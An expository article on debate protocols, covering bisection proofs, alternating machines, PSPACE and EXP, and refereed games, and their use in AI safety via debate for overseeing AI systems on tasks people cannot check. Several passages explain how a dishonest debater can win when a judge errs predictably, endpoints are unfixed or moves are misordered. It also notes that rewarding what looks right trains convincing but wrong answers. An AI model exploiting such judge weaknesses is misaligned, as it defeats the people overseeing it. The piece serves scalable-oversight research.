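# Debate protocols for checking claims about computation: winning strategies and the languages they decide

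## Machines, languages and games with a winning strategy

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two parties argue about the result of a computation before a judge who could not carry out the computation alone. The proponent claims that a machine accepts a certain input, and the challenger disputes this. They exchange messages, and the judge then applies a fixed rule to those messages to decide the winner. Complexity theorists were studying such contests in the 1990s. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed them as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for the people who supervise the training. Under the right rules, whichever party is right can always win, even if the judge is much weaker than both parties. Explaining when this holds requires some terms from the theory of computation and game theory.

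### Machines and the languages they decide

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell, and a state, which is one of finitely many. At each step the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. Although this model is simple, it can run any algorithm.

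A machine that checks whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s needs two working states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. On the input 1001 it starts in "even", goes to "odd" at the first 1, stays there across the two 0s, and returns to "even" at the last 1. It then reaches the blank cell after the input and accepts, having taken five steps and used five cells. On 1011 it reaches the blank in "odd" and rejects.

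A configuration consists of the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape at one moment. After two steps on 1001, the configuration is "odd, third cell, 1001". Each configuration determines the next one, and the two can differ only in the state, the head position and the cell the head has just left. Anyone who knows the table can therefore check one step of a computation, however long the computation is.

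The time T of a machine is the number of steps it takes, and its space S is the number of cells it uses, both as functions of the input length n. T can be much larger than S. A machine that counts in binary from fifty 0s to fifty 1s runs for more than 10<sup>15</sup> steps, though each of its configurations fits on a line of print. However, a machine with s states and a symbols that uses at most S cells has at most s · S · a<sup>S</sup> configurations. If it repeated one, it would loop forever, so if it halts, it halts within that many steps.

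A language is a set of strings that represent the yes-instances of a yes-or-no problem. For example, the question "Is 13 prime?" becomes "Is 1101 in the language of primes written in binary?" A machine M decides a language L if it halts on every input and accepts exactly the strings in L, written M(x) = 1 if and only if x ∈ L. The standard is usually looser for machines that toss coins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require such a machine to accept with probability above 2/3 when x is in L and below 1/3 when it is not (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023).

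### Human judgement as an oracle

Some steps in a real task have no table of answers to consult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, throw out studies with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. A program can do the statistics, but nobody can write one that defines "clear methodological flaw", so that step requires asking a person.

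An oracle machine is a Turing machine with this ability built in. It writes a query z on its tape and in a single step receives an answer O(z), which is 0 or 1, from a source called the oracle. M<sup>O</sup> means "M with its queries answered by O". In the caffeine example, M is the written plan, and O is human judgement together with any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the machine is again a plan in natural language, and a query is a question to a human. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also treats human judgement as a function that all parties can query.

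Human judgement is modelled as an oracle O for two reasons. First, an oracle can be queried but not inspected, which is roughly our position with regard to human judgement, and this rules out any protocol that depends on knowing how the answers come about. Second, each query the judge makes to O represents one paid human judgement, so a protocol with few such queries is cheap. The debaters may query O as well, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues take those queries to stand for a trained model's own prediction of what people would say, which takes no human time. If people disagree, the oracle can be random and answer 1 with probability 3/4, say, on a question where three raters in four would say yes.

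In this model, "x is in L" means only that the plan outputs yes when run with those human answers. If the raters are wrong about what counts as a flawed study, even a perfect protocol will reproduce their error.

### Five classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts languages by the resources needed to decide them. "Polynomial" here means at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵, and is a rough stand-in for "feasible".

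- P is the class of languages that a machine can decide in polynomial time.
- NP is the class of languages whose yes-instances each have a polynomial-length witness that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE is the class of languages that a machine can decide in polynomial space, however long it takes.
- EXP is the class of languages that a machine can decide in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
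- NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P: its yes-instances have witnesses of exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

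Each class in the list contains the one before it, and the proofs are short. A problem in P needs no witness, so it is in NP. A machine can try all the witnesses for an NP problem one after another, reusing the same stretch of tape, so NP lies inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXP by the count of configurations above, and EXP lies inside NEXP for the same reason that P lies inside NP. P differs from EXP, and NP from NEXP, because a machine with enough extra time can decide more languages. Hence at least one of NP, PSPACE and EXP must be strictly larger than the class before it, but nobody has proved which.

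Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, and the question remains open after a year in which AI systems settled many related ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, but Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none brought P versus NP closer to an answer. In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and a day later Basu and Sabin quoted him as feeling that a proof "is not far". Fortnow is just as sure that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The separation that matters most for debate is the weaker P ≠ PSPACE, which is also unproved.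 If P and PSPACE were equal, a polynomial-time judge could settle every PSPACE question without debaters.

### Games that one side must win

In the games considered here, two players take turns, and each sees every move the other makes. Nothing depends on chance, and play always ends with a winner after a limited number of moves. A strategy is a rule that gives a player a move for every position in which that player may have to choose. It is a winning strategy if it wins however the opponent plays.

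In any such game exactly one player has a winning strategy. The proof, called backward induction, labels each finished position with its winner and then works back one move at a time. A position gets the label of the player to move if that player can reach a position that already has their label. If every available move leads to a position with the opponent's label, it gets the opponent's label. Since the game is finite, the labelling eventually reaches the opening position, and the player named there wins by always moving to positions with their own label. The other player cannot also have a winning strategy, because if both used theirs in the same game, both would have to win it.

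Suppose four stones lie on a table, two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, either move leaves one or two stones, which the opponent takes to win. With four, the first player can therefore take one, leave three, and win whatever the opponent does.

The theorem depends on the moves being open. Suppose each player hides a coin under a hand, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Whatever either player decides to show, some choice by the opponent beats it, so neither has a winning strategy. The theorem also guarantees only that a winning strategy exists. For Go, the labelling would require working through a tree of positions far too large for any computer, and the player who has a winning strategy may not know what it is.

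To say that the proponent has a winning strategy is to say: there is a first move such that for every reply there is a second move such that for every reply, and so on, the judge finds for the proponent. With ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every", and H for the judge's rule applied to the question q and the moves, this reads

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

The proponent chooses the x's and the challenger the y's. To deny the statement, one turns every ∃ into ∀ and every ∀ into ∃, and changes the final 1 to 0. The result is precisely the statement that the challenger has a winning strategy, so backward induction and the ordinary logic of "not" agree. (One can also build the alternation of ∃ and ∀ into the machine itself, which gives what theorists call an alternating machine.)

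The plainest games of this form are formula games, in which the moves are truth values. Let the formula be

(x or y) and (not x or not y),

which is true exactly when x and y differ. The proponent sets x first and wants the formula true; the challenger then sets y and wants it false. If the proponent plays x = true, the challenger answers y = true and the second bracket fails. If the proponent plays x = false, the challenger answers y = false and the first bracket fails. So ∃x ∀y is false of this formula, and the challenger has a winning strategy: copy the proponent. Let the challenger move first instead, and the statement becomes ∀y ∃x, which is true, since the proponent now sees y and can pick the opposite. The formula has not changed at all, only the order of play.

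### What a debate protocol has to guarantee

A debate protocol for a language L turns each input x into a game of this sort. Both parties and the judge know x. The protocol lays down what messages the parties may send and how the judge picks the winner, and it also prescribes an honest strategy for each party, to be used when that party is on the true side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol decides L with completeness c and soundness s, where c is above 1/2 and s below it, if two conditions hold:

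- Completeness: if x is in L, a proponent who plays the honest strategy wins with probability at least c, whatever the challenger does.
- Soundness: if x is not in L and the challenger plays the honest strategy, the proponent wins with probability at most s, whatever the proponent does.

"Whatever" includes opponents with unlimited computing time. When nothing is random, c = 1 and s = 0, and each honest strategy is a winning strategy in the sense above. Otherwise a gap between c and s is enough, because the parties can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. With c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, as in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, 101 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 2%.

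The definition therefore requires two honest strategies, one for the proponent when the claim is true and one for the challenger when it is false. Let L be the set of lists in which no number occurs twice, and let the input be a list of a million numbers. The proponent claims that all the numbers are different. The challenger names two positions, the judge reads those two entries, and the challenger wins if they are equal. If the claim is true, the proponent does not have to do anything, since no pair can refute it. If the claim is false, the challenger has to sort the list, find a repeated number and name two positions where it occurs. If the list has a single repeated pair, a challenger who names two positions at random has about a one in 500 billion chance of finding it, so the false claim will nearly always stand. The judge applies the same rule whether the claim is true or false, so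 soundness depends on how the challenger plays. Even a sound protocol does not protect against false claims if the challenger is absent or unable to carry out the winning strategy.

A pair of positions is enough to prove that a list is outside L, but there seems to be no comparably short proof that a list is in L. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore defines two classes of languages. The first contains each language L for which every x in L has a proof that an oracle machine can check within a time limit, and the second contains each L for which every x outside L has such a proof.

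People who train AI systems are in the judge's position whenever the system can do something they cannot. Training rewards some outputs over others, so somebody must be able to tell which outputs deserve the reward. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that a person can demonstrate, which they liken to P, from tasks that a person cannot perform but can assess once they are done, such as a simulated robot's backflip, which they liken to NP. In harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long contract drafted by a language model, where one misplaced comma may cost millions and no expert has time to read every page for every training example. If the judge rewards whatever looks right, the system learns to produce convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. The judge needs a way to reward correct answers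 that it could not have computed, and debate supplies one if the reward goes to the winner and the true side can always win. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a master's move is the best one but can count the score after a second master has done everything possible to punish it.

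## The bisection protocol, and why the proponent wins exactly when the machine accepts

If two parties agree on how a computation starts and disagree on how it ends, they must disagree about some step in between. The bisection protocol finds such a step by repeatedly halving the stretch of computation in dispute, so a judge who could never run the whole computation needs to check only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present it as a warm-up to their other protocols, and its proof is short enough to give in full.

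### The moves

Let M be a machine that runs for T steps on input x and uses S cells. The parties have to fix the configurations at both ends of the run before anyone makes a move. At the start, x is on the tape, the head is on the first cell and the machine is in its initial state. The end needs a convention, because a machine could accept with many different tape contents. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, has the machine erase its work and return its head to the left before it halts, which leaves exactly one accepting configuration. By convention, a halted machine also stays in the same configuration at every later step, so the parties can round T up to a power of 2 and halve the run evenly.

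The triple (C, D, t) stands for the claim that M, started in configuration C, is in configuration D after t steps. The proponent opens with (start, accept, T). A round with current claim (C, D, t) proceeds as follows.

1. The proponent states a configuration E, supposedly the one M reaches from C after t/2 steps.
2. The challenger says which half is false: the first, (C, E, t/2), or the second, (E, D, t/2).
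3. That half becomes the current claim.

When t = 1, the halving stops and the judge consults M's transition table. The proponent wins if M goes from C to D in one step. The judge also checks that every configuration the proponent stated is well formed, with one state, one head position and legal symbols.

The published protocol has the third move backwards. In the 2023 preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the challenger sends the bit 1 if the error lies in the first half, but the next line makes E the new start and keeps the old end, which selects the second half. The 2024 version, in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML, has the same swap. The proof in both versions requires that after a 1 the start stays and E becomes the new end, and that after a 0 E becomes the new start and the end stays. Both versions also have the judge check the last two configurations that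 the proponent stated. The judge should instead check the two ends of the last remaining stretch, which the proponent may have stated several rounds apart.

### A dispute over eight steps

Let a configuration be a number from 0 to 16. Each step replaces x with the remainder when 2x + 1 is divided by 17. The run starts at 3 and ends at 3 after eight steps, but the proponent claims that it ends at 5.

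| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true run, from 3 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The run that ends at 5 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

The proponent states 10 for step 4. The challenger runs the rule for four steps from 3, gets 12, and disputes the first half. Disputing the second half would be a mistake, because four steps from 10 do lead to 5.

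The claim is now that 3 leads to 10 in four steps. The proponent states 15 for step 2, which is true, so the challenger picks the second half. The proponent states 14 for step 3, which is also true, so the challenger picks the second half again. That leaves the single step from 14 to 10. The judge checks this one step instead of all eight and calculates 2 × 14 + 1 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. The proponent claimed 10, so the challenger wins.

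The proponent took 3, 15 and 14 from the upper row of the table and 10 and 5 from the lower one. Every step along a row is correct, so the only false step is the one that crosses between rows. The proponent must cross somewhere but can choose where.

Either slip in the published protocol would have changed this result. Under the swapped rule, a challenger who reports an error in the first half has to argue about the second half, from 10 to 5, where every step is correct. A judge who checked the last two numbers stated, 15 and 14, would have found a correct step and declared the proponent the winner.

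If the proponent had claimed the true end value, 3, it could have taken every answer from the upper row. For example, if the challenger picks the second half, then the first, then the second, the proponent states 12, 0 and 8, and the judge confirms that 8 leads to 0.

### Proof that the true side wins

Write F(C) for the configuration that follows C, and Fᵗ(C) for the one that M reaches from C in t steps. The claim (C, D, t) is true when Fᵗ(C) = D. Everything rests on one fact about halving:

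*(C, D, 2t) is true if and only if there is some E for which (C, E, t) and (E, D, t) are both true.*

If (C, D, 2t) is true, let E = Fᵗ(C). The first half is true by definition, and the second is true because the last t of the 2t steps from C to D start at E. Conversely, if both halves are true for some E, then t steps lead from C to E and t more lead from E to D, so 2t steps lead from C to D. So if (C, D, 2t) is false, then for every E at least one of the two halves is false.

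The example is small enough to try every E. The false claim is that 3 leads to 5 in eight steps, and the proponent could state any of 17 numbers for step 4. Stating 12 makes the first half true and the second false, and stating 10 does the reverse. Each of the other fifteen makes both halves false.

For any claim (C, D, 2ᵏ), the proponent has a winning strategy if the claim is true, and the challenger has one if it is false. We prove this by induction on k. For k = 0, the claim concerns a single step, which the judge checks, so the side that is right wins. Now suppose the result holds for k − 1.

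- If (C, D, 2ᵏ) is true, the proponent states the configuration that M actually reaches halfway. Both halves are true, so whichever one the challenger picks is a true claim of length 2ᵏ⁻¹, and the proponent has a winning strategy from there.
- If (C, D, 2ᵏ) is false, at least one half is false whatever the proponent states. The challenger picks a false half, which is a false claim of length 2ᵏ⁻¹, and has a winning strategy from there.

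For the opening claim, this means the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when M accepts x, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0. Even with unlimited computing time, a player defending a false claim cannot find an E that makes both halves true.

### Savitch's search for a middle configuration

Walter Savitch used the same halving in 1970, long before debate protocols, to prove that if a nondeterministic machine decides a language with S cells of memory, a deterministic machine can decide it with about S² cells. A nondeterministic machine's table may allow several moves at a step, and the machine accepts if some sequence of allowed moves ends in acceptance.

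Fortnow's *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 18* (2003) gives the algorithm. To check whether C can lead to D in at most 2ᵏ steps, it tries every configuration E as the midpoint and checks whether C can lead to E and E to D, each in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. When k reaches 0, it looks up the answer in the table. Each level stores only a few configurations, and the second half can reuse the memory from the first. There are about S levels, each using about S cells, so the total is about S² cells.

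The algorithm uses little memory but takes a lot of time. In the example with 17 numbers and eight steps, each of the three levels has up to 17 middles with two halves each, so the search may need up to 34 × 34 × 34 = 39,304 checks of a single step. The debate needs only one such check, because at each level the proponent names one middle and the challenger picks one half to examine.

Lipton (2009), in *Savitch's Theorem*, traces the idea to a paper that Philip Lewis, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns presented in 1965. They were studying context-free languages, which are described by the kind of grammar used for programming languages, and they needed to keep track of a stack of up to n symbols in only about (log n)² cells. Savitch, then a graduate student of Stephen Cook, saw that their method had little to do with grammars. Lipton, drawing on conversations with the people involved, says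 that Cook and Savitch phoned Hartmanis to praise the paper and ask technical questions, and that Hartmanis realized how close the 1965 paper had come to their result only when he saw what they had written.

Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer later turned the search into a game by modifying Savitch's algorithm to run on alternating machines, which have ∃ and ∀ built in. "Try every E" became ∃E, a move for one player, and "check both halves" became ∀, a move for the other. In *Favorite Theorems* (2005), Fortnow credits this modification with leading to a series of results about the difficulty of games.

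### What the debate costs each party

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state as a theorem that if an oracle machine decides L in time T and space S, then L has a debate protocol in which the honest parties run in time O(T log T), and the judge runs in time O(S log T) and makes O(1) oracle queries. Here O(…) means "at most some constant times". All three bounds follow because halving T repeatedly reaches 1 after log₂ T rounds.

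An honest proponent can find the configuration halfway along the current stretch by running M for t/2 steps from the start of that stretch. Over the whole debate this takes T/2 + T/4 + … + 1 = T − 1 steps. An honest challenger can use the same number of steps by running only the first half of each stretch, starting from C. If the run reaches the stated midpoint E, the first half is true, so the second half must be false because the whole claim is false. If the run reaches any other configuration, the first half is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the challenger run both halves, which roughly doubles the work but doesn't change the bound.

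The factor log T comes from tracking the head's position while simulating M. This position is a number of up to about log T bits, so each simulated step may take O(log T) time. Writing out the configurations adds at most S log T, which is no more than T log T because a machine cannot visit more cells than it takes steps.

The judge reads about log T configurations of S cells each and then checks one step, so it does O(S log T) work. It queries the oracle only if that step is an oracle query. If the oracle is a human judgement, a debate about a plan that calls for a million such judgements therefore uses at most one.

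For the fifty-cell binary counter, the debate has fewer than sixty rounds and the judge reads only about three thousand symbols, but the honest parties still need enough computing power to run the counter.

The number of possible configurations limits log T to a constant times S, so the judge's time is at most O(S²), which matches the memory bound in Savitch's theorem for the same reason. When S is polynomial in n, so is the judge's time, and the protocol can therefore decide every language in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. However, the judge saves no time when S is close to T. If a program fills new memory at nearly every step, reading log T of its configurations takes longer than rerunning it. One remedy is to exchange short fingerprints of the configurations instead. *Refereed Delegation of Computation* uses hash functions to produce such fingerprints in a protocol with logarithmically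 many rounds.

### What the honest side needs in order to win

The proof assumes a fixed start and end, an agreed time bound, honest parties who can compute configurations, a judge who can reliably check one step, and a proper turn for each party. If any of these is missing, the wrong side can win.

If the proponent may choose the start, then in the example the proponent would choose 5, follow the lower row of the table and never state anything false. If the end is left unspecified, the proponent can follow the upper row instead and, when the challenger asks about the second half, defend a run that ends at 3. The judge then finds a correct step and upholds the claim about 5, although nobody has defended it. Bun's convention of a single accepting configuration rules this out. An extra opening move in which the proponent commits to one accepting configuration would also rule it out. Savitch's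 algorithm, in Fortnow's version, similarly tries each accepting configuration in turn.

The time bound T matters because a machine may never halt. Suppose a machine follows the rule of the example and halts only when it reaches 5. If it starts at 3, it cycles through the same eight numbers forever. The claim that it halts is false, but without a T there is no last configuration, and so no midpoint at which to split the computation. If the proponent may pick any T, the claim becomes definite, but T can be so large that no challenger could run the machine far enough to refute it. T can also be too small. If M accepts at step 1,000 but the parties have agreed on T = 512, the claim they are debating is false, so the challenger wins even though M accepts.

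For machines with limited space, the number of possible configurations gives a safe bound on the number of steps, which is 16 for the 17 numbers here. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires, in its definition of a debate, that the length be the same for every input of a given size and that both parties know it in advance.

The honest parties must also be able to compute the configurations. A proponent defending the true claim that the run ends at 3 can no longer force a win after mistakenly stating 11 for step 4, because the challenger can then choose a false half. A challenger who cannot run the rule has to guess. Against the proponent in the example, who makes only one step false, all three guesses are correct with probability one in eight. In a run of T steps the chance is one in T, which for the binary counter is less than one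 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

If M consults human judgement, computing a configuration requires predicting every human answer up to that point. One wrong early prediction can change every later configuration and so lead even an honest proponent to state false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate AI systems by assuming that the parties can predict human judgement very accurately on any query. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

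The judge has to be right about whichever step comes up, which is far more demanding than being right about most steps. If a judge's only mistake is believing that 14 leads to 10 instead of 12, the proponent in the example wins with the false claim, because the challenger's correct choices lead to the step that the judge gets wrong. The proponent can also lose with the true claim that the run ends at 3, because a dishonest challenger can pick the first half, then the second, then the second again, and arrive at the step from 14 to 12, which this judge rejects. By choosing halves, a challenger can steer a debate about a true claim to any of the run's T steps, so the proponent can lose if the judge wrongly rejects even one of them.

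Random mistakes do much less harm. A judge who errs on one check in a hundred, whatever the step, gives the wrong verdict in one debate in a hundred, because each debate contains only one such check. Repeating the debate can reduce this further. Errors that a debater can predict are the dangerous ones. In the slides for their ICML talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions that human judges systematically get wrong as a problem for future work.

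Finally, the protocol must fix who makes each move and in what order. If the challenger could state the middle configuration as well as choose the half, it could defeat a true claim by stating 10 for step 4 and then disputing the half that ends in 10. If the challenger had to choose a half before the proponent stated the middle configuration, the proponent could defend a false claim. It would answer "first half" with 12, which 3 does lead to in four steps, and "second half" with 10, which does lead to 5. Choosing the half first changes ∃E ∀half to ∀half ∃E, as in the formula game, where swapping the order of play swapped the winner. A party that stops answering must also forfeit, because otherwise a proponent about to lose could refuse to state the next configuration.

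### When the machine has a choice of moves

For a nondeterministic machine, the claim becomes "some sequence of t permitted moves leads from C to D". Such a sequence still exists exactly when there is a halfway configuration E, with one sequence of permitted moves leading from C to E and another from E to D. The same induction works, except that the judge now checks that the last step is a move the table permits. Bun describes the game in this general form. One player names a configuration on an alleged path to acceptance, the other tells them to continue with the part to its left or to its right, and the first player has a winning strategy exactly when a path exists.

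When the machine has a choice at each step, an honest challenger can no longer find the false half by running it once. Suppose that at each step the machine may either replace x by 2x + 1, as before, or add 1, again keeping the remainder after division by 17. The proponent falsely claims that 3 can lead to 14 in exactly four steps, and states 9 as the middle value. The first half of the claim is true, since adding 1 to 3 gives 4, and 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. A challenger who uses only the old rule gets 3, 7, 15, wrongly concludes that the first half is false, and loses by disputing it. The second half is the false one, but to be sure of that the challenger has to follow all four two-step sequences from 9, which end at 5, 3, 4 and 11.

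With two options at each step, there are 2ᵗ sequences of length t, and showing that D is unreachable means ruling out all of them. The challenger can do this faster by marking, one step at a time, all the configurations that M can reach, but their number may be exponential in S. In the deterministic case, a single run of t/2 steps was enough. So the winning strategy still exists, but a challenger with limited time may be unable to play it. The proponent must also search, because defending a true claim requires finding a path to acceptance.

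If the run is short enough to write down, the protocol can require the proponent to commit to all the machine's choices at the outset. In the example, the proponent would announce a list such as "add, double, double, add", where "double" stands for the old rule. The machine is then deterministic, so the challenger can rerun it with those choices and find that it does not get from 3 to 14, since no list does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this for languages in NP. The proponent opens with a witness w, and the parties then debate a deterministic machine that checks the pair (x, w). The challenger has to refute only that witness, not show that none exists. The proponent still has to find a witness when there is one, and the bound on the honest parties' time covers only the time after they have it. Machines that toss coins raise a different difficulty, because a rerun tosses the coins afresh.

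## Which languages a weak judge can decide when the debaters are all-powerful

If both debaters can compute anything and never make a mistake, the languages the judge can decide depend only on how many messages the debaters send, how long the messages may be, and who sees them. When both debaters see every message and the judge runs in polynomial time, the judge can decide exactly the languages in PSPACE. This result comes from the study of alternating Turing machines, whose existential and universal states correspond to the two debaters.

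### Machines that accept by winning a game

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) added a second kind of branching to nondeterministic machines. Each state of the resulting alternating machine is accepting, rejecting, existential or universal, and the machine's configurations are labelled as follows.

- An accepting configuration gets a 1 and a rejecting one gets a 0.
- An existential configuration gets a 1 if at least one of its possible successors has a 1.
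- A universal configuration gets a 1 if all of its possible successors have a 1.

The machine accepts if its starting configuration is labelled 1. The labelling is again backward induction, on a game where the proponent chooses the move at existential configurations and the challenger chooses at universal ones, so the machine accepts exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy. Some branches may run forever, so a configuration gets a label only when the branches that halt determine it. For example, a universal configuration with one successor labelled 0 is labelled 0, even if its other branches never end.

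The time of an alternating machine is the length of the game, and its space is the size of a position. The main theorems of Chandra and colleagues translate both into the resources of ordinary machines:

- alternating machines with logarithmic space decide exactly P;
- alternating machines with polynomial time decide exactly PSPACE;
- alternating machines with polynomial space decide exactly EXP;
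- alternating machines with exponential time decide exactly the languages that ordinary machines decide in exponential space.

A debate game with polynomially many moves decides the languages in PSPACE. If positions have polynomial size but play may last for exponentially many moves, the game decides the languages in EXP. An ordinary machine can solve this longer game in exponential time by listing every position and updating labels for which debater can win from each one until no label changes.

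Conversely, every language in EXP has a game of this kind, in which the players trace a dispute back one step at a time instead of using bisection. Suppose the proponent claims that a certain cell holds the symbol z after step t. If we write the machine's state into the tape beside the head, four neighbouring symbols at step t − 1 determine z. The proponent names those four symbols, which must yield z under the machine's table, and the challenger picks one to dispute. If the claim about z is false, at least one of the four must be false too. The challenger can therefore keep the dispute on a false claim until it reaches step 0, where anyone can check it against the input. The players need to remember only a step number, a cell number and a symbol, which takes about log T bits for a run of T steps.

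Bisection takes about log T rounds, but each message contains a whole configuration. The game about single cells has short messages but takes up to T rounds. Neither works for a polynomial-time judge if the run is exponentially long and uses exponential memory. A debate must overcome this limitation to decide languages beyond PSPACE.

### Why open debate decides exactly PSPACE

Let the judge have polynomial time, and let the debaters exchange polynomially many messages of polynomial length, all of them open.

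Every language in PSPACE has such a debate, because bisection takes only polynomially many rounds when the machine's space is polynomial. A machine with ten states, three symbols and 100 cells can run for up to about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> steps before it halts, but 169 halvings reduce a dispute about the whole run to a single step.

Conversely, every language with such a debate is in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out which side would win. It searches the possible debates one at a time, labeling the positions by backward induction. It tries a first message for the proponent, then a first reply for the challenger, and so on until the transcript is complete, and then applies the judge's rule. It then tries every other possibility for the last message before going back one message further.

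The machine stores only the current transcript, a label for each position in it, and the memory needed to apply the judge's rule. It reuses that memory for the next transcript. A debate with 20 messages of ten bits each has 2<sup>200</sup> possible transcripts, about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>, but the machine stores only one 200-bit transcript at a time. The search takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

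Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, calls the match between open games and PSPACE "extremely robust". The class is still PSPACE when random coin tosses replace the challenger's moves, leaving a single prover to convince the judge.

Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example of what such a debate can settle. There are 11 primes below 32, but suppose the proponent claims 12. The challenger asks for the total to be split, and the proponent claims 6 primes below 16 and 6 from 16 to 31. The first count is right, so the challenger disputes the second. The proponent then claims 3 primes from 16 to 23, which is right, and 3 from 24 to 31, which is wrong because only 29 and 31 are prime. The challenger disputes that range, and three more splits might end in the claim that 27 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that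 27 is 3 × 9. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate takes 200 splits, while the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

### What a fixed number of messages can decide

Bisection needs more rounds as the machine's memory grows. If the number of messages is the same for every input, the judge can probably decide much less. Irving and colleagues work through the cases by number of messages. With no messages, the judge answers alone, which gives P. With one message, the proponent can supply a witness, which gives NP. If the challenger may then reply, the debate decides the languages of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which make up Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In general, k messages give the k-th level, ΣₖP. Chandra and colleagues obtain the same levels from polynomial-time alternating machines that start in an existential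 state and switch between existential and universal states at most k − 1 times.

The claim that some smaller circuit computes the same function as a given one belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The proponent presents the smaller circuit, the challenger replies with an input on which the two circuits supposedly differ, and the judge runs both on it. The judge needs the challenger because nobody knows a fast way to check that two circuits agree on every input.

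Irving and colleagues also give an everyday example, in which two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali after the second message but Alaska after the third. Each further reply can overturn the verdict, so a limit on replies can change who wins.

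Bisection takes fewer rounds if the proponent divides the disputed stretch into more pieces each time. With 1,000 pieces, three rounds are enough for a run of a billion steps. But if the number of rounds is fixed and messages have polynomial length, the run can only be polynomially long, and a polynomial-time judge could carry it out alone. Nobody has proved that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ from one another or from PSPACE, though most researchers believe they do.

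### Private messages to the judge

The judge can decide more languages in a refereed game, where it exchanges messages with each debater that the other cannot see. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that a single round decides exactly PSPACE and polynomially many rounds decide exactly EXP, according to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014). In each round, the judge sends each debater a question and both answer. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) counts a round as two turns, and lists the power of games with a fixed number of turns, three or more, as an open question.

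With secrecy, one round can thus achieve what takes polynomially many rounds in an open debate. As in the game with the hidden coins, a debater may have to choose at random to stay unpredictable, so a good strategy guarantees a high probability of winning. The search through transcripts no longer finds the winner, because a debater must act the same way in all positions it cannot tell apart, and so the machine cannot settle one branch without considering the others.

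*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with proving that these games can be solved in exponential time. Their method solves such a game in time polynomial in the size of its tree, which here is exponentially large. Feige and Kilian showed that the games can decide every language in EXP by using arithmetization, which rewrites a computation as equations between polynomials. A judge can test these equations at a few random points, even when the record of the computation is far too long to read.

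### Separate copies of a debater

Another rule change lets the judge question separate copies of the proponent. The idea grew out of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, in which the dishonest side could leave a term vague and decide what it meant after seeing which part of the argument was under attack. Exponentially long configurations cause the same problem, because the proponent cannot write them out in full and can fill in the missing parts later.

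A short program can describe a network of 2<sup>200</sup> points by determining which pairs of points are joined. The proponent claims that one can colour the points with three colours so that no two joined points have the same colour. The colouring is far too long to write down, so the challenger names two joined points, and the judge asks one copy of the proponent for the first point's colour and another copy for the second's. Each copy sees only its own question, because a single proponent who heard both could name two different colours even if no valid colouring existed. If a valid colouring exists, the copies answer from it and win. If none exists, any fixed way of answering gives some joined pair the same colour, and the challenger wins by naming that pair.

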